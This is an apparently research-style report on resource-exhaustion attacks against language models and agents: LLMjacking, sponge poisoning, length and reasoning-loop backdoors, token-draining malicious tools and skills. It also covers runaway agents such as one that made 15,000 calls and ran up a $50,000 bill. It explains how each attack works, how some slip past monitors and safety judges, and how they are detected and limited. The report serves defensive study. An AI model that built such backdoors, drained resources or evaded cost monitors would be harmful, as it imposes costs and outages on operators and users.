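Accidents in 2026 show how much an AI system can spend before anyone stops it. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a study by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial company used an agent to correct errors in its accounts. Nobody had attacked the agent, but it came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. It kept trying to fix the problem, making over 15,000 calls in under an hour, which disrupted live transactions and ran up the $50,000 bill. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from Pogorelec's article.

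The bill comes to about $3.30 per call, which would buy 1.1 million input tokens at Sonnet 4.5's January price. Either the agent sent an enormous amount of text with each call, it used a very expensive model, or the bill included other cloud services. The agent spent as much in an hour as the always-on change would add in five and a half days in the million-request example, or the backdoor in three weeks.

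Smaller accidents are easier to compare with an ordinary user's bill. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio, describes discovering that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. He had set his prepaid balance to buy another $1,000 of tokens whenever it ran out. He blamed much of the waste on the agent's mistakes and on conversations that drifted from what he wanted, and complained that he had no way to dispute the charge.

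Lichtenberg also mentions much larger overruns. Uber reportedly used up its AI coding budget for 2026 within four months. If Uber had planned to spend evenly over the year, it was spending at three times the planned rate, more than the 2.2-fold increase from the always-on change. Amazon reportedly spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving people access without usage caps. In a survey by the security company WitnessAI, 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year.

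Much of the spending at Uber and Amazon presumably paid for useful work, so these figures aren't estimates of waste. But they suggest that an attacker's extra tokens could go unnoticed for a while, because a company that expected its AI bill to triple might not look closely if it doubled.

### Stolen accounts

Criminals already profit from running up other people's AI bills without tampering with a model. In a practice known as LLMjacking, they steal the password or access key to a company's AI account, then use it themselves or sell access to others. The company pays for the resulting requests.

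*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike. In May 2026, an attacker took over a cloud account through a long-lived access key, gave the account more permissions and unlocked the provider's AI models. The account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider's rate limits slowed it down. Many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's own customers. CrowdStrike did not report the final bill. If every request had succeeded and produced a 500-token answer at $15 per million tokens, the output alone would have cost about $1,500.

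Other victims have paid much more. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports Google's finding that LLMjacking has produced more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. A model altered to add 600 tokens to every answer would need to receive about 11 million requests a day to waste that much. An attacker with a stolen key can run up the same charges without any customer traffic, if the account's limits allow it.

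CrowdStrike also found that Cost Harvesting was the most common Impact technique it saw in the year to June 2026. Impact techniques made up only 8% of all the ATLAS techniques it observed, so Cost Harvesting made up at most 8%. Shivam separates LLMjacking, where the attacker wants to use the models, from Cost Harvesting, where the attacker wants to increase the bill. But reselling stolen access also produces a huge bill, and the logs may not show which the attacker wanted, so the ranking doesn't establish that many attackers set out to cause financial damage.

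### Who could gain

Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which criminals searched for exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. Researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. According to Techzine, the sellers charged 40% to 60% less than the retail price. At those discounts, stolen use worth $100,000 at retail prices would bring in $40,000 to $60,000. Techzine also reports that the average price of a stolen AI account doubled in 2026.

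Training a model to waste tokens earns an outside attacker nothing directly, because nobody will buy the useless text. People who receive a share of the usage fees could profit. For instance, a contractor who fine-tunes a model and then hosts it for the customer would earn more from longer answers. So would a provider that charges by the token, but only until customers compared its bills with a competitor's, and billing fraud is easier for a dishonest provider. Li and colleagues argue that overly long answers undermine a model's commercial success, which gives a provider a reason to avoid them but could also give a competitor a reason to cause them.

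Someone who can get harmful software onto a company's systems will usually make more money from data or AI access than from running up its bill. Mandiant reports that in February 2026 researchers found malicious skills for the OpenClaw assistant that posed as useful add-ons. These real-world skills installed hidden remote access and programs that steal information, whereas Clawdrain used the same route to waste tokens. Mandiant also describes criminals who pool premium AI accounts to share their cost. Wasting tokens makes more sense for an attacker, such as a rival or a disgruntled insider, who wants to hurt a particular company.

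None of the accidents and thefts described here began with a model that someone had trained to waste computation. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because such an attack wouldn't produce the warning signs that expose a stolen account. Shivam lists those signs as sudden increases in requests, unfamiliar regions, unusual models and activity outside working hours. After an always-on change, the same customers would send the same number of requests to the same model at the usual times, but each answer would cost more.

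## Detecting waste from bills, outputs and weights

A customer who pays a provider to run a model sees the output text and the number of tokens billed. A company that runs the model on its own machines can also log each token, the time each request takes and the model's activations. Anyone who has the weights can test the model before deploying it.

### Comparing a task with similar tasks

The simplest monitor compares a task's resource use with the usual amount for similar tasks. It has to record more than tokens, because sponge poisoning raises energy use without adding tokens, and a stuck agent may write little while making many tool calls. Energy is the hardest to record because a busy server works on many requests at once and its power meter shows only the total.

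A total bill can hide an attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up the bills of several agents. A monthly total that rises from $22,000 to $22,500 and then $23,000 looks like ordinary growth, even if it includes some requests that cost 10 to 100 times the usual amount. Splitting the bill by agent, task type and user makes such requests easier to find.

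Average token use across different kinds of task is also a poor baseline. Coding agents use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning task, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). If one request in a thousand changed from single-round reasoning to agentic coding, average token use would rise 4.5-fold without any attack.

Usage varies from run to run even on the same task. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), a coding agent repeated each task ten times on the same code, and the run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives a spread of 1.34 for identical instructions. This may be the same amount of variation, because if 1.34 is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the highest and lowest of ten runs would usually differ by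 a factor of about 2.5. The same paper cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed 30-fold.

With a standard deviation of that size, a tester can detect a doubling by running a task about twice with the suspect model or tool and twice without it. LeechHijack's malicious tool gave an agent extra work that added only 18.6% to a normal request. Detecting that would take about 24 runs of each kind, counting a difference of two standard errors as detection.

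The baseline also changes with how users write. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, reducing a full specification to a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%. A single trial run costing eleven cents cut the typical error in predicting a new task's token use under other instructions and effort settings from 161% to 36%.

A customer who has only the bill can do less. Providers usually hide reasoning traces but charge for them, and *CoIn* (2025) points out that customers can't check whether the hidden tokens are real. It proposes that a trusted third party audit them, and reports catching up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another audit that needs about 70 queries to identify a provider that misreports its token counts. Both audits target dishonest providers. If a backdoor makes the model generate the extra tokens,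 an honest provider's count is still correct, so an audit of the count alone should find nothing wrong.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 100,000 requests a day, and 100 of them contain the trigger for a backdoor that makes answers very long. The monitor raises an alarm when a request uses more than four times the usual number of tokens for its type. That happens with 97% of the triggered requests, but also with 2% of normal ones, because some questions need long answers. The share of alarms that are real is

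*sh* / (*sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

where *s* is the share of requests with the trigger, *h* is the share of those that raise an alarm, and *f* is the share of normal requests that do. With these invented rates, the monitor raises 97 real alarms and 1,998 false ones a day. An engineer who spent five minutes on each would need about 175 hours.

A higher threshold helps if the attack is large enough:

| Alarm threshold | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
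|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the usual tokens | 97 | 1,998 | 4.6% |
| 20 times the usual tokens | 90 | 50 | 64% |

A backdoor that only triples the length of an answer would rarely reach either threshold.

Counting alarms by account can help more. Suppose 5,000 accounts each send 20 requests a day, and all the triggered requests come from five of them. If the monitor keeps the lower threshold but reports only accounts with at least five alarms in a day, it finds all five attackers. If long answers are spread at random among the other accounts, it reports an innocent one about once every five days. But some real customers may always ask for long reports, and they would be reported every day. Counting by account also does little against the backdoor of Li and colleagues that reacts to an everyday word, because its extra tokens are spread over many honest users.

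An always-on change may not make any single answer look unusual, but it raises the average. If normal answers average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, the average of 10,000 answers has a standard error of only 10 tokens. An increase of 600 tokens in that average would be unmistakable, but it would be difficult to show that the model caused it.

### Strange prompts and repetitive answers

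A perplexity filter looks for unnatural text in the prompt. A language model reads the text and estimates how likely each token was, given the tokens before it. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>n</sub>*, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p<sub>i</sub>*)

If every token has a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Jumbled text has higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter is suited to detecting attacks such as Engorgio, whose optimised prompts are mostly gibberish. A related method, ONION, deletes one word at a time and checks whether the rest becomes much more natural, which can expose a single odd word in a normal sentence. Neither method can detect an always-on attack, because the prompt is ordinary.

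Repetition checks instead examine the answer, and may count how often a short sequence of tokens recurs or how many distinct tokens the answer contains. *LoopGuard* (2026) treats text as a possible loop when fewer than 20% of its tokens are unique and the text is highly compressible. It then checks whether the repetition persists, since brief repetition may be harmless. Some answers, such as lists and computer code, are supposed to be repetitive.

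These checks work fairly well on accidental loops. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, sampled answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and marked where each loop began. In their main test of the model Apertus, 116 of about 3,650 answers fell into a loop. A rule that counts repeated token sequences detected 99% of the loops and falsely flagged 3.2% of normal answers. The rule therefore produced roughly as many false alarms as correct detections, even though loops were about 30 times as common as the attacks in the invented example.

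The test also shows why a detector's timing matters. A rule that flags any answer reaching the 4,096-token limit separates loops from normal answers almost perfectly, but only after the model has generated all the waste. On Apertus, it raised the alarm a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began. The rule for repeated sequences raised it after 187 tokens, and stopping the model then would have avoided about 94% of the looping text. On Llama, the same rule missed 19% of the loops. A rule that measures repetition over a longer stretch of text detected all of them, after a median of 262 tokens.

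### Reading the model's activations

A company that runs its own model can also look for loops in the model's activations. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RecurrentDetector, a detector based on the observation that a model's activations repeat when its text does.

For each token, the detector records which units in the model are active. It then calculates the share of units that are in the same state for every pair of tokens. A token's highest share measures how closely the model's activity matches its activity at some other point in the answer. This share stays around 85% in ordinary text and rises above 95% in loops. The detector starts checking after 400 tokens, which is longer than 78% of the answers in a large collection of real conversations. A small neural network then classifies whether the model is looping and, if so, stops it. Each classification takes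 0.36 milliseconds, compared with the 14 to 25 milliseconds that GPT-4o takes to generate a token.

Yu and colleagues tested the detector on six open models. On average, it detected 83% of the loops and falsely flagged 2.6% of normal answers. The reported accuracy was 95%, but detection rates varied widely between models. The detector found every loop in the smaller Vicuna model but only half of those in Llama 2 13B. Its accuracy on Llama 2 13B was still 95% because less than a tenth of the test answers were loops. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored about 90%. If only one answer in a thousand were a loop, the average rates would produce about 31 false alarms for each loop detected, and each false alarm would cut off a useful answer.

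Other researchers try to predict loops before they start. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Circular Reasoning* that warning signals appeared in reasoning models an average of 1,500 tokens before the text began to repeat. De Negri and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of their three models. Of the loops that the basic probes detected, 66% on Apertus and 59% on Llama set off the first alarm before they started, but only 26% did on Mistral. The false-alarm rate was about 5%.

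An early warning is useful for steering a model back to a good answer, but it saves little more computation than detecting a loop soon after it starts. On Apertus, the basic probe's median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop started, and the repeated-sequence rule's came 187 tokens after. If not stopped, the loop would have run for more than 3,000 tokens.

Loops are also easier to detect than overthinking, because a model that overthinks may write varied sentences that are all relevant to the question. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes RADAR, a method that uses the model's attention patterns, meaning which earlier tokens it draws on at each step, to distinguish excessive reflection from repetitive looping. The distinction matters because a monitor that interrupts all long reflection will also interrupt some that the model needs.

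### How FragToken compared with other attacks

Wang and colleagues tested five checks on FragToken and several other attacks. Two of the checks, perplexity and ONION, examine the prompt. The third counts repeated three-token sequences in the answer. The last two are based on RecurrentDetector, one using the highest similarity between activations and the other a trained classifier. The table shows the percentage of 50 prompts and answers that each check flagged:

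| Model or attack | Perplexity | ONION | Repetition | Activation similarity | Activation classifier | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 22% |
| Plain request for a long answer | 0% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Engorgio | 100% | 52% | 2% | 0% | 28% | 100% |
| LoopLLM | 24% | 68% | 42% | 22% | 42% | 92% |
| Repetition backdoor (P-DoS) | 8% | 24% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
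| FragToken | 4% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

The checks flagged every answer from the repetition backdoor of Gao and colleagues, 18% of FragToken's answers, and 22% of the unmodified model's. The last two rates differ by only two answers out of 50, so the difference doesn't mean that FragToken's answers look more normal than the unmodified model's.

Wang and colleagues generally set each threshold so that about one normal example in 20 would exceed it, which explains most of the 22%. Five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together flag 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, of normal traffic. An operator who adds more checks detects more kinds of attack but also stops more normal requests.

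The experiment is a weak test of the two activation checks. According to the paper's appendix, the checks used only the first eight tokens of each answer, whereas RecurrentDetector normally waits for 400. Wang and colleagues also converted each answer back to the canonical split before running the checks. This removed the unusual tokens that distinguish FragToken, so the activations came from normally tokenized text. The classifier's training examples included answers from the repetition backdoor and LoopLLM, and the test reused them, so its 100% on the repetition backdoor is unsurprising. The ordinary repetition check also reached 100%, without any training.

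The combined figure leaves out a separate alarm for answers that reach 90% of the 2,048-token limit. FragToken's answers averaged 834 tokens on these prompts, compared with 326 for the unmodified model, so this alarm would probably catch some of the longer ones, but it would also flag legitimate long answers.

### Counting the tokens behind the text

None of the five checks measures the token inflation ratio, which Wang and colleagues use to report their attack's strength. A company that hosts the model and logs token IDs (the numbers that identify each token) could calculate the ratio by comparing each logged answer with the canonical split of the same text.

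This looks like a much better test for FragToken than checking the text. Normal models have a ratio of almost exactly 1, while the attacked models averaged at least 1.47 on every benchmark. Long questions and long answers don't raise the ratio by themselves, so the company wouldn't need to decide how long an answer should be.

Wang and colleagues didn't test the ratio as a detector, and their averages don't show how much it varies between individual answers. Normal models also sometimes depart from the canonical split, so a company would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic before using the ratio to block anything. Because FragToken affects nearly all traffic, averaging the ratio over a few hundred ordinary answers should be safer than judging each one.

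A log that stores only text doesn't show how many tokens the model used to write it. A customer of a paid service could compare the billed number of output tokens with the canonical count, which is the number of tokens the tokenizer produces when it encodes the answer. This works only if the provider publishes its tokenizer and the bill excludes hidden reasoning. An unexplained difference could come from the model or from billing fraud. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token* describes how an auditor with access to the model can estimate the average number of tokens it uses to write a given text. Comparing that estimate with the canonical count should help distinguish the two causes.

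### Watching an agent's whole run

Checks on single answers can miss waste that builds up over many tool calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou and colleagues tested several monitors against their malicious tool. A perplexity filter that read both the user's request and the tool's reply was ineffective because the tool's text was no more unusual than ordinary tool descriptions. They also asked the agent's own model whether it should abort suspicious behaviour, and gave the full record of each run to two models designed to judge safety. These three monitors each flagged less than 3% of the attacks, though they flagged the OverThink attacks much more often.

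Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model didn't object because the long tool calls looked like a required part of the task. The safety judges check for dangerous or offensive content, and the attack produced none. But it multiplied output at least 65-fold, so a monitor that compared each run's token count with a baseline for the same tool would almost certainly have detected it. They recommend defences based on such behavioural baselines but didn't test one. A baseline would be harder to set for agents that do long and varied work than for the single-tool tasks in their study.

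A company may be able to collect the necessary data without access to the agent's internals. *TraceAegis* (2025) proposes looking for abnormal behaviour in the record of tool calls at the network gateway, where a monitor can observe the order of the calls and each one's input and output. This record would show repeated calls to one tool with unusually long inputs, but not a long reasoning trace that never reaches a tool.

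Tests of agent monitors often use far more attacks than a company would face. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) therefore counts alerts per 1,000 audited sessions, so a company can see how much work a monitor would create. Its detectors read finished sessions and send suspicious ones to an analyst. Such a monitor can identify a wasteful tool for next time, but only after the company has paid for the session that triggered the alert.

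In their survey, Zhang and colleagues call for separate records of what each part of an agent uses, including its tools, memory and messages to other agents. They find that the field has no standard way to compare defences against attackers, and that most existing methods aim to make normal models more efficient. A method that shortens the average answer may do nothing about the rare request that triggers a backdoor.

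### Searching a model for a trigger

Ordinary test prompts rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so trigger inversion searches for it. Li and colleagues developed a version for backdoors that lengthen answers and tested it on their own poisoned summarisation models.

The obvious method is to try many words in the request and keep those that lengthen the summary most. This mostly finds words such as "expanded" and "detailed", which make any model write more. Li and colleagues therefore give each candidate phrase *z* the score

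*J*(*z*) = Δ*L*(*z*) − *λC*(*z*)

where Δ*L* is the average number of tokens by which the summaries exceed the short reference summaries. *C* measures how much the phrase resembles an open request for length. To calculate it, they compare the model's internal state after three requests: one for a short summary, one for a long summary, and one containing the candidate. *C* is high if the candidate moves the state away from the short request in the same direction as the long request does. The coefficient *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises this resemblance.

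In one poisoned model, with *λ* at 500, the word "Expanded" had a Δ*L* of 240 and a *C* of 0.124, for a score of 178. One word of the real trigger had a lower Δ*L*, 221, but scored higher, at 185, because its *C* was only 0.073. The penalty moved "Expanded" from first place to 100th and the trigger word from 150th to seventh. Several unrelated tokens, such as "Csv" and "table", still ranked above the trigger word.

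These lengths are hard to reconcile with the attack results. The full trigger made this model's summaries 2.3 times as long, which would add about 85 tokens to a typical 65-token summary, not 221. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The search first scores every English token in the model's vocabulary and keeps the ten best. It then tries adding another token to each, keeps the ten best combinations, and continues until an extra token improves the score by less than 10%. If the winning phrase lengthens summaries by more than a threshold, the search reports a backdoor. The tester chooses *λ* and the threshold by making five clean and five backdoored copies of the suspect model and finding settings that separate the two groups. The tester doesn't need the original training data or a model known to be clean.

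| Search | Poisoned models flagged, of every 10 | Clean models flagged, of every 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Length with the penalty | 8 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| Length alone | 10 | 7 to 10 |

The ranges cover four models, two sets of documents and up to three triggers. The penalty makes the search usable, because a search for length alone flags nearly everything. With the penalty, the search recovered the everyday-word trigger 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, compared with never without it.

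The false-alarm rate is still high for screening many models. Across all the tests, the search with the penalty flagged 13 of 80 clean models, or 16%. If one model in a hundred on a download site had such a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 models would flag about ten poisoned models and 160 clean ones. Unlike an alarm from a cost monitor, each alarm comes with a phrase that a person can inspect and test.

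The search is slow but practical for one important model. One pass over the vocabulary took 7 to 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. If one pass takes time *T*, finding a three-token trigger takes about *T* + 10*T*(2 + 3), or 51*T*. Choosing the settings requires a similar search on the ten copies, which adds 210*T*. The total, 261*T*, is 30 to 87 hours on one processor, or roughly 3 to 9 hours on ten.

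Larger models and models that write more would take longer to test, because generating the answers takes most of the time. Li and colleagues tested only models with 0.6 to 12 billion parameters, and let them write at most 512 tokens. Each pass could be many times slower with a reasoning model that averages several thousand tokens. They also tested only summarisation, where a tester can easily collect short and long reference answers. Short and long versions of a mathematical proof or an agent's work are much harder to define, so the method may need a different measure for those tasks.

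The search also covers only triggers made of English tokens. It might miss the Deadlock Attack of Zhang and colleagues, whose trigger is a single rarely used token, though a search of the entire vocabulary should find it easily. An always-on attack such as FragToken has no trigger, so a tester has to compare the model's token use with that of a clean version.

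## Spending limits, model repair and supply checks

Monitoring takes time and misses some attacks, but an operator can limit the resources an attack uses without knowing its cause. The simplest way is an output budget, a hard limit on the tokens a model may generate for one request or session. An operator can also try to repair the model, or check it more carefully before accepting it.

### Choosing an output limit

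A limit per answer caps what any one answer can waste, but it does little if set high and cuts off answers that customers need if set low.

Suppose a service gets 10,000 ordinary requests a day. Of these, 7,000 need 300 tokens, 2,500 need 1,000, 450 need 4,000 and 50 need 15,000. An attacker sends another 100 requests with a trigger that makes the model write until it reaches the limit. If an unfinished answer is useless, the service wastes tokens on the attack and also on the ordinary answers it cuts off:

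| Limit per answer, tokens | Ordinary answers cut off | Tokens wasted on the attack | Tokens wasted on unfinished answers | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,550,000 |

Lowering the limit from 5,000 to 2,000 saves 300,000 tokens on the attack but wastes another 750,000 on unfinished answers. Customers who try again would add to the waste. On days without an attack, any limit below 15,000 only does harm.

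The limit is much less effective against a change that affects every answer. If all answers doubled in length, a limit of 5,000 would cut off 500 ordinary answers instead of 50, and total output would still rise by 76%.

Wang and colleagues measured something similar with FragToken, under a limit of 2,048 tokens. On everyday instructions, the attacked model averaged 834 tokens, so the limit did not prevent most of the waste. When they asked for detailed answers, the original model averaged 887 tokens and the attacked one 2,020, so most of the attacked model's answers must have reached or nearly reached the limit. At an inflation ratio of 4.77, those 2,020 tokens held only about as much text as 420 normal ones. Users who wanted detail therefore got less than half as much text as before, while the model generated more than twice as many tokens.

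Separate token limits for different tasks would reduce the waste from these attacks. If a user requests a one-sentence summary, a service could allow 60 tokens instead of 5,000. The length backdoor of Li and colleagues, which replaces a 30-token summary with a 157-token one, could then waste at most 30 tokens instead of 127, though the user would get an unfinished summary.

### Limits on a whole agent run

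A token limit on each response does little to stop an agent from wasting tokens over many steps. The agents that Zhou and colleagues attacked averaged more than 57,000 output tokens per task, even though each response was limited to 16,384.

Zhou and colleagues also tried limiting the total tokens in a session and the number of tool calls. Both limits capped the worst-case cost, but the attack still succeeded with most models even under tight limits, and used as much of the remaining budget as the limits allowed. They conclude that such limits reduce the damage but don't detect or prevent the attack.

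That conclusion understates the value of the limits, because a successful attack counts the same toward the success rate whether it wastes 5,000 tokens or 80,000. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, a session limit of 10,000 tokens would reduce the 315-fold increase to at most 38-fold. That limit should rarely interfere with normal work on these tasks, since the highest normal average for any model was 1,298 tokens.

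The success rate under tight limits is also hard to interpret. The malicious tool withholds the correct result until its last call, so an agent stopped before then should have no answer and fail the task. The attacker presumably adjusted the number of calls to fit each limit. A real attacker would have to know or guess the limit, and a wrong guess would make the task fail, which the user would notice.

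A session budget also has to count input tokens. In the Clawdrain tests by Dong, Lu and colleagues, the strongest attack made Gemini 2.5 Pro process a median of 218,697 input tokens but produce little output, so no reasonable output limit would have stopped it. An input limit of 100,000 tokens would have stopped that attack but not the middle-strength one, which made Gemini process 91,556, almost seven times the normal amount. The same limit would leave little room for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which normally processed 60,593. The operator therefore needs a different limit for each model and type of task.

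Dong, Lu and colleagues call for controls on the resources a skill uses over a whole run. A separate budget for each skill would let the software disable a wasteful skill while the agent continues with its other tools. The software should also block automatic retries with the same skill, which would use as many resources again.

### Ceilings and alerts

A spending ceiling blocks further work once spending reaches a set amount, while an alert only sends a notification. Providers and agent tools may call either one a "budget" or a "limit". An operator can check which one they have by setting a one-dollar threshold on a test account, exceeding it, and seeing whether the next request goes through.

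The difference between an alert and a hard limit matters most when an agent spends quickly. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report ran up $50,000 in under an hour. At a steady rate, an alert set at $5,000 would have gone out after about six minutes. If an engineer had stopped the agent half an hour later, the bill would have reached about $30,000. A ceiling set at the same amount as the alert could have stopped the agent near $5,000. At the average cost per call, a limit of 200 calls would have stopped it at about $670.

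Even a ceiling can let through more than its nominal amount if the software checks only what the agent has already spent. A stricter check allows the next call only if

*spent* + *i* × *p*<sub>in</sub> + *R* × *p*<sub>out</sub> ≤ *budget*

where *i* is the number of input tokens in the next call, *R* is the output limit, and *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> are the prices per token. Suppose an agent has spent $0.90 of a $1 budget and its next call has 20,000 input tokens and an output limit of 4,096. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's January 2026 prices, that call could cost 12 cents, so the software would refuse it. If several agents share the budget, the software also has to reserve money for calls in progress, or they could all pass the check at once.

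Automatic top-ups, such as the one Branden Jenkins had set up for his coding agent, defeat a spending limit. But a strict limit for a whole company can take its service offline, as in the earlier example where the daily budget ran out after about 14 and a half hours. Separate limits for each user, agent or product, with alerts set well below them, would contain the damage better.

### Limits on a shared service

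A service with many customers also has to stop any one of them from using up everyone's capacity, usually with a rate limit on each account. A limit on requests per minute works well only if all requests need about the same amount of work. An account with 20 requests a minute can get 10,000 tokens from answers of 500 tokens each, or about 328,000 from a backdoor that makes the model write 16,384 tokens each time. A limit of 20,000 tokens a minute would allow twice the normal use but only one of these long answers.

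Rate limits can't single out an attacker when honest users' requests cause the waste. With FragToken's 2.56-fold increase in token use, 20,000 tokens would cover about 16 ordinary answers instead of 40. Customers would start reaching their limits without having changed anything, and would probably complain to the provider.

If the server schedules requests by giving each account a turn, an attacker's long answers mainly delay the attacker's own later requests. PD3F, a defence framework from 2025, estimates how many resources requests will use, schedules them accordingly, and ends excessive output early. This approach suits a service where a few malicious requests compete with many normal ones. If an always-on change to the model has made every request use more computation, reordering requests doesn't reduce the total work.

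A service can also record past requests and block users who send many similar ones. Cinà and colleagues point out that this would quickly expose someone who reuses a few sponge examples. It would not stop sponge poisoning, which raises energy use on ordinary inputs.

These limits are useful even without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey of resource consumption threats that when DeepSeek-R1 launched, traffic was heavy and the model's reasoning needed more computation than expected, so capacity ran out and the service was disrupted.

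### Methods that shorten reasoning

Researchers have developed many ways to make reasoning models write less. Some train the model with a reward for brevity or on examples without redundant steps. Others have it do part of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of text, or ask it to be concise. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that many such methods are designed for efficiency rather than security.

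A method can improve efficiency without weakening an attack. Suppose a model normally writes 1,000 tokens, but 1% of requests contain a trigger that makes it write 20,000. If a new method shortens normal answers by 30% and doesn't affect triggered ones, the operator sees average output fall by 25%, from 1,190 tokens to 893. But each triggered answer is now 19,300 tokens longer than a normal one, up from 19,000, and the attack's amplification factor rises from 20 to 29.

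Zhang and colleagues tested three such methods against their Deadlock Attack, using four models and primary-school maths problems. Chain of Draft limits how much the model writes at each step, Concise Chain-of-Thought tells it to be brief, and NoThinking makes it skip the section normally reserved for reasoning. With each method, every triggered run still reached the 4,000-token limit. Average running times were between 96 and 131 seconds, compared with 106 to 119 seconds without any defence. (The paper labels these figures as tokens, but they match the running times it gives elsewhere.)

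Even when a prompt asks for brevity, the altered embedding makes the model likely to write "Wait" or "But" after each sentence. Skipping the reasoning section doesn't help if the loop continues in the answer.

The test is weaker evidence about other attacks. The Deadlock Attack's output soon becomes near-meaningless repetition, whereas BadReasoner adds checking steps that resemble ordinary overthinking, and a request for brevity might remove some of those. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test methods that retrain the model to be brief. Such training might not help either, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger would train the model only on requests without it.

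Zhang and colleagues suggest finding the altered embedding and making the model unlearn it, but they didn't test this. If the defender knows which model the attacker started from, an easier fix is to copy the trigger token's original embedding back into the altered model. This should undo the attack completely if the attacker changed nothing else.

### Retraining and pruning sponge-poisoned networks

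Cinà and colleagues tried to repair their sponge-poisoned image classifiers by reversing the attack. The attack's training goal rewards non-zero activations, so they changed the sign of that term and trained the networks further, this time penalising non-zero activations. An energy ratio of 1 means that skipping zeros saves nothing:

| Pictures and network | Accuracy, clean → poisoned → repaired | Energy ratio, clean → poisoned → repaired |
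|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 92.3% → 90.9% → 90.4% | 0.749 → 0.922 → 0.770 |
| CIFAR10, VGG16 | 88.0% → 87.9% → 85.5% | 0.689 → 0.894 → 0.713 |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 94.7% → 92.9% → 92.7% | 0.767 → 0.967 → 0.858 |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 93.3% → 93.2% → 90.3% | 0.708 → 0.956 → 0.912 |
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 76.2% → 78.1% → 78.0% | 0.673 → 0.978 → 0.564 |
| CelebA, VGG16 | 77.1% → 79.7% → 78.7% | 0.627 → 0.984 → 0.555 |

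The repair removed about 88% of the extra energy use on CIFAR10. On the faces in CelebA, the repaired networks used 11% to 16% less energy than the clean ones, because the new goal rewards zeros whether or not an attacker removed any. The repair was much less effective on the traffic signs in GTSRB, where VGG16 still used 29% more energy than a clean network and its accuracy was three percentage points lower.

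Repair is also expensive. Cinà and colleagues found that after a short round of training, the poisoned networks used more energy or were less accurate than clean ones, and that a full repair cost as much as training a new model. They conclude that the customer would do better to discard the poisoned model. In their scenario, the customer hired a contractor because training was too expensive, so the likely remedy is to hire a different one.

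Pruning uses far fewer resources. It removes parts of a trained network that contribute little, and developers already use it to fit models onto small devices. Hasan and colleagues tested two kinds on sponge-poisoned models that recognise activities from motion sensors. Weight pruning removes individual weights, while neuron pruning removes whole units and their connections. They removed between 10% and 50% of the weights or neurons.

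Removing 10% of the neurons significantly reduced energy use and running time, with similar accuracy. Removing more reduced both further but also lowered accuracy, especially with neuron pruning. Weight pruning gave higher accuracy and shorter running times than neuron pruning.

This is weak evidence that pruning undoes the attack. Pruning also made the clean models use less energy, so some or all of the saving may be unrelated to the poisoning. A fair test would compare the poisoned model with a clean one after equal pruning. Hasan and colleagues plotted both models' energy use but gave no figures for the gap, and the differences were marginal to begin with.

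The result for weight pruning is puzzling too. Setting individual weights to zero could save energy on a chip that skips zero weights, but it should save little on the ordinary graphics card used in this test.

### Removing a backdoor that lengthens answers

A backdoor is easier to remove once the defender knows its trigger. Li and colleagues used trigger inversion to find a likely trigger in each of their poisoned summarisation models. They then added that phrase to 150 clean requests for short summaries and 150 for long ones, left the correct summaries unchanged, and briefly fine-tuned the model on these examples. This trains the model to produce summaries of the requested length even when the phrase is present.

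Before the repair, the real trigger made summaries 164% to 727% as long as normal. Afterwards, they were 100% to 114% as long, close to those from clean models given the same phrase (100% to 106%). The repair doesn't need the original training data. It also worked when the search had recovered only part of a three-word trigger, although the two highest figures after repair, 112.8% and 113.5%, were for such triggers.

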